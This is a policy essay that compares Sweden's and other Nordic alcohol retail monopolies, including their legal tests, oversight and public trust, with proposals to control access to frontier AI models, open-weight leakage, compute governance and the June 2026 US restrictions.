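Alcohol from outside a retail monopoly takes only part of the market because every bottle costs money to make and transport. Sweden's unrecorded litre per person is equivalent to about 30 million bottles of vodka a year, which someone has to distil, transport and hide every year. A smuggler who wants to sell twice as much needs roughly twice as many vans and runs a greater risk of being caught by customs. Systembolaget still sells 72 per cent of the alcohol that Swedes drink, and its prices, opening hours and age checks apply to all of those sales.

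However, this leakage does more harm than its share of the volume suggests. Trolldal notes that unrecorded alcohol is concentrated among the heaviest drinkers, and people who buy from distance sellers drink more and binge more than customers of the state shops. Leakage can also push a government to loosen its own controls. Finland cut its alcohol tax in 2004 because Estonia was about to join the EU and the government expected Finns to buy cheap Estonian alcohol instead. Alcohol deaths rose after the cut.

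### A model needs smuggling only once

A person who downloads a model can copy it for almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. It does not run out, so nobody has to bring more across a border. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove its safeguards.

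Developers usually release weights on purpose, but a single theft could have the same effect. Access to hosted models leaks on a smaller scale, for example when an approved customer shares a login with someone who was never checked. The provider can stop this by closing the account.

Closing an account does not stop a customer from training another model on the answers they have already collected from a hosted model. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models. Their chairmen write that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models in order to reproduce their abilities. If they are right, checking customers also slows down the makers of rival models, an effect that customer checks at liquor shops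 do not have.

Access controls may still reduce the harm from heavy use of AI, as they do with alcohol, because most people who spend hours with a chatbot want a convenient app and few will set up their own model to avoid a time limit. Open-weight models are a greater problem for rare misuse, because a determined attacker needs only one copy.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as the best open one and counting the time between them, but they use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index. AISI set models 70 hacking tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of cyber ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the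 longest tasks that models can finish. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Estimate | Date | Ability measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | Summer 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
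| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

Open-weight models trail closed ones by more in cybersecurity than in general ability, though AISI found that the cybersecurity gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. The overall gap also changes from day to day. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

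These figures probably understate how far open-weight models lag behind the strongest models in existence, since Raschka compares only publicly released models and companies may reach the same scores earlier with unreleased ones. Benchmarks also leave out much of what a real attack requires. For example, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders.

The most worrying comparison is with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. According to the House chairmen, an American AI developer reported in September that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits at a comparable level. The developer competes with Zhipu, so it has a reason to stress the threat. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed an earlier Zhipu model and found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work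 at its release, but well below the strongest closed American models. If the September report is right, restricting access to Mythos kept that ability scarce for about five months.

### Chinese models in American companies

The House chairmen found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, citing Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026) reports that the companies used them for customer assistance, coding and stocktaking. The models are cheap, easy to adapt and almost as good as the best American ones.

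The chairmen could not say how widespread the practice is. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling buyers where it came from. The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove, and argue that an AI model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast. Both are Republicans who want a tougher line on China, and three companies are too few to show how common the models are. But the difficulty of counting them matters for a monopoly. Sweden can estimate smuggling by asking people what they bought, whereas someone using a renamed model may not know that it is Chinese.

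These models help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used a Zhipu model to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. No company could suspend the account of an attacker who, the House chairmen write, breached several financial institutions in South Korea in the autumn using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

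### Foreign users after the June cut-off

The US order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos in June 2026 gave foreign customers a reason to look for models that nobody can switch off. RUSI expects the episode to push other countries to use open-weight models and to build models of their own. Around the same time, the European Commission announced plans for AI tools developed in the EU, and a group of British companies including BAE Systems said it would design a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

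These are announcements, and nobody has published figures that show customers leaving American models because of the order. Some of the interest also predates it. Chile's president presented Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, and Singapore's national programme already built on Alibaba's open Qwen models. The order probably strengthened an existing trend. It resembled closing every Swedish state alcohol shop for two weeks without notice, which would have led many customers to try the Danish websites.

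The supply of open-weight models may not last either. The House chairmen report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and that the Chinese government has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have applied to American developers, but the best open models are Chinese.

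### What a few months are worth

If open models catch up within months, a monopoly on the strongest models only delays misuse. AISI, like Ee and colleagues, sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

The value of the window depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose hospitals use a restricted model to find their security flaws and fix 10 per cent of those remaining each month. They would have fixed 27 per cent after three months and 52 per cent after seven. If they fixed 30 per cent a month, the figures would be 66 and 92 per cent. Spending on hospital technicians could therefore matter as much as guarding the model for longer. A critic quoted by The Next Web says that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their tactics in a week.

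A delay of a few months helps less against biological weapons. It might give companies that make DNA to order enough time to improve their screening of suspicious requests, but it would not be long enough to vaccinate the public against an unknown virus. If an ability is so dangerous that no affordable preparation would help, delaying its spread by half a year is a weak defence, and the case for stopping developers from publishing the weights of models with that ability at all becomes stronger.

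As new models arrived, a monopoly would keep holding back roughly the latest few months of progress, for as long as open models lagged behind. It should also stop restricting older abilities once anyone can download a model that has them, because refusing honest customers then protects nobody. That was part of Anthropic's complaint in June. Regulators could test the best open models regularly and remove an ability from the restricted list when one of them matched it. Without such a rule, the monopoly's staff would have little reason to shorten the list.

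### Computing power as the distillery

Governments have long found it easier to watch distilleries than drinkers, because a distillery is large, stays in one place and needs deliveries of raw material. The nearest equivalent in AI is the computing power used to train models. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, while a cluster of 100,000 such chips, running perfectly, would need 28 hours. Few organisations own clusters of that size, and few companies make the chips.

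*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this bottleneck to stop dangerous training runs. A registry would track advanced chips from the factory to the buyer. Companies selling computing power would have to check who their customers are. Chips could carry built-in limits on how much training they allow, or need a renewable licence to keep working. Inspectors would audit the supply chain and usage records. One of the writers works for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models. The proposal would need international agreement, and some of the hardware does not exist yet.

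Customer checks by computing providers are the easiest part to introduce. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs. A cloud company can see, without reading a customer's data, that the customer has rented thousands of chips for a month. But a customer could split the work between providers, as methamphetamine gangs once sent buyers from shop to shop for cold medicine, so the providers would need to share records.

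The threshold for these checks would be hard to set. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the 10²⁵ above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Its training used perhaps eleven times as much computing power, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less computing power than before.

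Controls on training also do little about models that are already public. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. No cloud company would notice an order that small, though customer checks could still catch someone who ran thousands of copies at once, since that takes a lot of chips. Luong's *Two Loops* argues that American limits on chip exports to China, which mainly target the training of frontier models, may not stop China from applying AI throughout its factories, because open models need less computing power to use.

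## Who controls the gatekeeper

Every control on customers gives someone the power to refuse them. If a private company unfairly rejects an applicant, a competitor may accept them, but a monopoly's refusal is final unless someone can overrule it. The Nordic alcohol monopolies are restrained by the laws that created them, the ministries in charge of them, the courts, and the limits of public tolerance.

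### The legal mandate

Systembolaget's exclusive right comes from the Swedish Alcohol Act, and an agreement with the state sets out how the company must behave. The agreement that took effect in 1995 required it to prevent harm from alcohol as far as possible, and also to give good service, make new drinks known to customers, cover its costs and earn the state a reasonable return. These duties can conflict, since a new shop in a remote town improves service there but probably also increases drinking.

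Systembolaget now says it exists for "one reason", to minimise alcohol problems by selling responsibly and without a profit motive. The company could easily rewrite this statement, so it matters where the purpose is written down. In 2024 an official inquiry proposed that the Alcohol Act should name public health as its purpose, and the company supported the idea in its *Remissvar avseende En trygg uppväxt utan nikotin, alkohol och lustgas* (2024). A purpose set in the act would be harder to change, because amending an act takes a vote in parliament, while a government can renegotiate an agreement with its own company in private.

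Members of parliament can also question the company directly at its annual meeting, which is open to the public, according to Systembolaget's (2023) notice of that year's meeting.

### Health ministry or finance ministry

Health ministries oversee the alcohol monopolies in Norway, Finland and the Faroe Islands. Finance ministries oversee those in Iceland and, since 1 January 2023, Sweden. WHO reports that the Swedish government said the move did not change its restrictive alcohol policy, which stayed with the health ministry. Finland's government has considered moving its monopoly, Alko, to the ministry responsible for trade.

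In Sweden, the finance minister is now responsible for Systembolaget as a state company, while the social affairs minister is responsible for the monopoly's purpose. Questions in parliament soon reflected this split. In 2023 one member asked the finance minister how she would prevent Systembolaget from losing money if breweries and vineyards could sell to visitors (Finansdepartementet's *Svar på fråga 2022/23:584 av Marianne Fundahn (S)* (2023)). Another asked the social affairs minister to guarantee that the monopoly would survive (Socialdepartementet's *Svar på fråga 2022/23:708 av Rasmus Ling (MP)* (2023)).

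Supporters of the monopolies worry that a finance ministry will care more about the return on capital than about public health. The tobacco monopolies justify some of that worry, but the five small alcohol monopolies are too few to show whether the choice of ministry matters. Iceland, whose monopoly is under the finance ministry, has very few alcohol deaths, while Finland, whose monopoly is under the health ministry, has a rate near the EU average. Finland's monopoly, Alko, has a small share of the market, which probably explains more of the country's death rate than the choice of ministry does.

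### The grocer who challenged Systembolaget

On 1 January 1995, the day Sweden joined the EU, a grocer named Harry Franzén sold wine without a licence. He had bought it from Systembolaget or imported it from Denmark. When prosecutors charged him, he argued that the monopoly itself broke EU trade law.

In the European Court of Justice's *Criminal proceedings against Harry Franzén* (1997), usually called the Franzén judgment, the judges let Systembolaget keep its monopoly. They held that a government may keep a commercial monopoly if it does not put goods from other member states at a disadvantage. Nobody in the case disputed that Systembolaget served the public interest by protecting health, so the judges did not weigh the evidence on that. They concentrated on how the company treated its suppliers:

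- Its criteria for choosing drinks had nothing to do with where a drink came from. It invited offers from every licensed producer and wholesaler and judged them on price, commercial record and blind tastings.
- It gave a rejected supplier its reasons in writing, and the supplier could challenge them before an independent board.
- Customers could get what they wanted without great difficulty. Systembolaget had 384 shops and also delivered orders through about 550 rural outlets, 56 bus routes and 45 postal rounds.
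- It promoted drinks impartially and told customers about new ones.

In 1997, the European Court of Justice ruled against Sweden's alcohol import licences. Only companies with a production or wholesale licence could import alcohol, and an application cost 25,000 kronor even if it failed. The government could not show that the fees and storage rules were proportionate to the health aim, or that a milder rule would not have worked. In *Rosengren* (2007), the court also rejected Sweden's ban on private individuals importing alcohol.

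In *Hanner* (2005), the European Court of Justice found that Sweden's state pharmacy monopoly, Apoteket, failed the Franzén tests. Apoteket's agreement with the state gave rejected producers no right to an explanation and no independent body to complain to. The lack of these safeguards was enough to fail the tests, so the court did not need to find that Apoteket had favoured Swedish medicines.

A monopoly can pass these tests and still produce lopsided results. According to the Franzén judgment, in the first eight months of 1996 Systembolaget accepted 85 of 227 offers from Sweden (37 per cent) and 619 of 10,484 from other member states (6 per cent). Swedish suppliers may have known better what Swedes wanted to drink, and foreign suppliers sent far more offers than any shop could stock. The judges did not examine the gap because the questions before them concerned the rules, not individual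 decisions. The tests also protect only suppliers, so they do nothing for a customer whom the shop refuses.

Outside supervision continues in small ways. Konkurrensverket, the competition authority, noticed that customers searching Systembolaget's website by grape variety could not find wines available only to order. It asked the company about this, and the company changed the search.

Butler's *Alcoholic Goods and Sweden* (2022) argues that the Franzén judgment was badly flawed and that the court's later rulings have moved away from it, though WHO considers the monopoly's legal basis stable. Butler also warned that letting Swedish producers sell to visitors would discriminate against foreign producers, which could give ordinary shops a right to sell alcohol too. Sweden has allowed such sales since June 2025 and the monopoly has survived so far, but Butler's argument is about how judges would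 rule if a foreign producer or a supermarket sued.

### Public confidence

Swedish voters could end the monopoly, and many once seemed ready to. The share of Swedes with high confidence in Systembolaget rose from 24 per cent in 2004 to 58 per cent in 2022, when only 5 per cent had low confidence. Support for selling strong beer, wine and spirits in grocery shops fell from 50 per cent in 2001 to 28 per cent in 2022. *Svenska folket tycker om Systembolaget* (2023), which reports on the survey behind these figures, ranks the company level with the election authority and just below libraries and museums.

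WHO attributes the rise to a clear health mission and better service, including self-service shops and trained staff. The rise may look a little steeper than it should because 2004 came soon after the discovery that shop managers had taken benefits from suppliers.

In Norway, 60 per cent of survey respondents said in 2023 that Vinmonopolet should keep its exclusive right to sell wine and spirits. In Finland, by contrast, support has fallen: 55 per cent called Alko a good way to reduce harm from alcohol in 2024, compared with around 70 per cent in the late 2000s. This may be partly because Alko now sells so little of the alcohol Finns drink.

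A monopoly that depends on public support has to please people, which can conflict with its purpose. Longer opening hours and home delivery make Systembolaget more popular but also make alcohol easier to get.

### Rare whiskey in Virginia and Oregon

Paying staff a fixed salary does not stop them from misusing a scarce product. Some American bourbons cost a few hundred dollars in a state shop and sell for thousands on the resale market, because the state adds a standard mark-up instead of charging what collectors would pay. Knowing where the next bottles will appear is therefore valuable.

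In Virginia, an employee of the state liquor authority obtained internal lists of the shops about to receive rare bottles, and collectors in Facebook groups paid for the lists. After leaving the authority, the employee pleaded guilty to computer trespass in 2022. In Oregon, an internal investigation found that the director of the state liquor commission and several other managers had arranged to have rare bourbons, including Pappy Van Winkle, set aside for themselves. They paid the normal price, but other customers had to rely on luck or a lottery. The governor called for the director's resignation, and he left in February 2023. State prosecutors later decided not to bring charges.

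These were petty abuses, and the victims were other collectors, but the people involved ran the system. Early access to a restricted AI model could be worth far more to a security firm than a bottle of bourbon is to a collector. An official could move a friend's application up the queue or tell an investor which firm was about to get approval. A public seller could reduce the temptation by publishing waiting times and approval rates, logging every change to the queue, and barring staff from holding shares in applicants.

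### The June 2026 measures against the same tests

For two and a half weeks starting in June 2026, the US government controlled who could use Anthropic's strongest models, without setting up a monopoly. The table compares its two measures with the standards Systembolaget met in 1997.

| Test | Systembolaget | Executive order of 2 June | Directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, in its agreement with the state | No, the benchmark is classified | No |
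| Reasons given | Yes, in writing | No published duty to give them | A letter without details, according to Anthropic |
| Appeal | Independent board | No published route | Private talks with the government |
| Equal treatment | Same rules whatever a drink's origin | Outsiders cannot check | One company's models, closed to all foreigners |
| Independent supervision | Competition authority, national courts and an EU court | None announced | Limited court review |

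Courts have limited power to review American export controls because the main law on them, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution.

The government has some reason for secrecy, since developers could tailor their models to a published benchmark and a public account of a jailbreak could teach people to use it. But officials can still explain their decisions to independent reviewers. American courts already hear classified evidence in closed session, and judges or experts with security clearance could review an AI order in the same way. An urgent order could take effect at once and expire after, say, ten days unless the reviewers agreed to extend it.

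The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the June arrangements a "licensing system in disguise". It opposes anything like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve medicines before companies can sell them, because it expects political favouritism and legal uncertainty. Still, it prefers the FDA to the June arrangements, since the FDA has to decide on technical grounds and explain its decisions, and Congress oversees it. Cato also mentions reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. If the reports are right, one company received a formal order and another a quiet request, and outsiders cannot tell whether the models differed enough to justify the different treatment.

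*What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay on the Substack newsletter Out of Control, compares the directive to a sudden, unexplained FDA order that everyone stop drinking milk. Like Cato, it calls for Congress to pass a law with clear standards. It also suggests that the episode may suit Anthropic, which had called for government power to block dangerous models and can now point to a precedent.

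### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to give some users access to the strongest models before others. But it objects that a few people now decide who gets access as a matter of national security, out of public view.

The first problem is fragmentation. Each company draws its own tiers, and governments add their own demands. Independent evaluators who test models for safety do not know how much access to expect, and the EU's code of practice asks companies to give them "appropriate access" without defining it. The second problem is exclusion, because people outside the United States can lose access to a model overnight. The third is capture. With no shared standard, each company negotiates with the government alone, and a company that has just fallen out with Washington is in a poor position to refuse its demands.

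A single public retailer would remove most of the fragmentation, because it would have one set of tiers and one application process. It would make exclusion worse if it served only one country. Its effect on capture is harder to predict. Companies would no longer bargain separately over which customers to admit, but they would all depend on the same buyer, and the largest companies would have the most to gain from influencing it.

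The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries about that second kind of capture, in which the companies come to control the regulator. It cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who argued that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to confuse the public's interest with that of the existing companies. Under President Carter, Kahn ran the board that set American air fares and routes, decided that it could not be fixed, and worked to abolish it.

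R Street extends the argument to government shareholdings. The Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar influence over an AI company could pressure it over its models' output. R Street quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation, warning that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

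### The case for public control

People who want public control reply that companies already hold this power, since OpenAI and Anthropic decide which hospitals and security firms get their strongest tools. Voters cannot remove a company's board, whereas government bodies have to follow constitutional rules, answer to legislators and, in many countries, release documents on request.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) go beyond their earlier proposal for a public option. They want the US government to take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them, and to run them as public agencies. Each company would be split in two. National laboratories supervised by Congress would develop the models, and bodies like public water or electricity utilities, often local or regional, would run the models for the public.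 The agencies would take no money from advertisers, and Congress could limit training runs according to their cost and benefit. Schneier and Sanders point to public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore.

Their plan would remove the race for investors and customers, which a neutral retailer would leave in place. Local ownership of the computers would also make it harder for one official to switch off everyone's access. But the plan leaves open who would decide on dangerous abilities and how a refused user could appeal. It relies on Congress to supervise the laboratories, and Congress has often struggled to supervise secret national security work. Without new limits, the national part of the system would answer to the same executive branch that sent the letter of 12 June.

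Cato disagrees with Schneier and Sanders about ownership, but both sides want Congress to play a larger part than it did in June. Franzén's procedural tests could apply under either plan, because a private licensee and a state agency can both publish criteria and give reasons.

### Power that a liquor shop never had

If Systembolaget refused to sell wine to a newspaper editor, the newspaper could still publish. A state that alone decided who could use frontier AI could do much more damage. It could deny journalists with thousands of leaked documents the best tools for reading them, or leave an opposition party or a law firm suing the government with weaker models than the government's own. If it hosted the models, it could also read what these people asked. It could also secretly give a customer worse answers, which would be harder to prove than a refusal.

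The closest precedent in the alcohol trade is the Swedish ration book, which people could lose for not paying their tax. A permit to buy spirits therefore became a way to enforce good behaviour in general. In a related case, Hungary's government was suspected of using tobacco concessions to reward its friends.

American officials have already used other powers against critics. R Street notes that the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war with Iran. RUSI reports that the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company sued. A government that also controlled sales of frontier models would have a quicker way to punish a critic.

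An American AI retailer would also have a new kind of power over other countries. Swedes who dislike Systembolaget can shop in Denmark, and foreigners barely notice the monopoly. The June directive, by contrast, cut off hospitals, banks and researchers in allied countries, none of whom had a vote in the United States. Systembolaget's suppliers can take complaints to a court that the Swedish government does not control. A French hospital with a complaint about the American retailer would have no comparable court unless governments created one by treaty.

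Open-weight models would limit the abuse, because a newspaper that the state refused to serve could use one a few months behind the best. But attackers could use these models too, and a government that banned them to keep dangerous abilities scarce would also take them away from its critics. Limiting the monopoly to a short list of dangerous abilities would help more, because a journalist would rarely need a tool for writing exploits and could still buy ordinary models from private companies.

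### Restricting access and free speech

Critics quoted in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* call the June directive "a prior restraint on expression justified by speculative risk". A prior restraint is an order that blocks expression before it happens, and American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would harm national security.

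The closest case also involved export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed an arms-export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion with too few safeguards. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and the government then loosened the rules. Lawyers can therefore use the panel's ruling as an argument, but it does not bind other courts.

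Other cases favour the government. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was a form of speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did. The government could make the same argument for restricting a model that breaks into computer networks. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, and gave great weight to national security.

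It is also unclear whose speech is at stake. A developer can argue that its model's answers express the developer's own choices, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Users may have a stronger free-speech claim. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist publications from abroad, because many would be afraid to put their names to such a request. A register of people who want to use AI models could discourage them in the same way.

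In 1965, the Supreme Court held that a state could require films to pass a censor before they were shown, but only if the censor had to justify any ban, decide quickly and allow a prompt court ruling. An AI licensing law with deadlines, written reasons and fast appeals would have a better chance in court than an unexplained letter. It would also be easier to defend if it covered only abilities such as writing software exploits, since people use general-purpose models mostly to read, write and argue.
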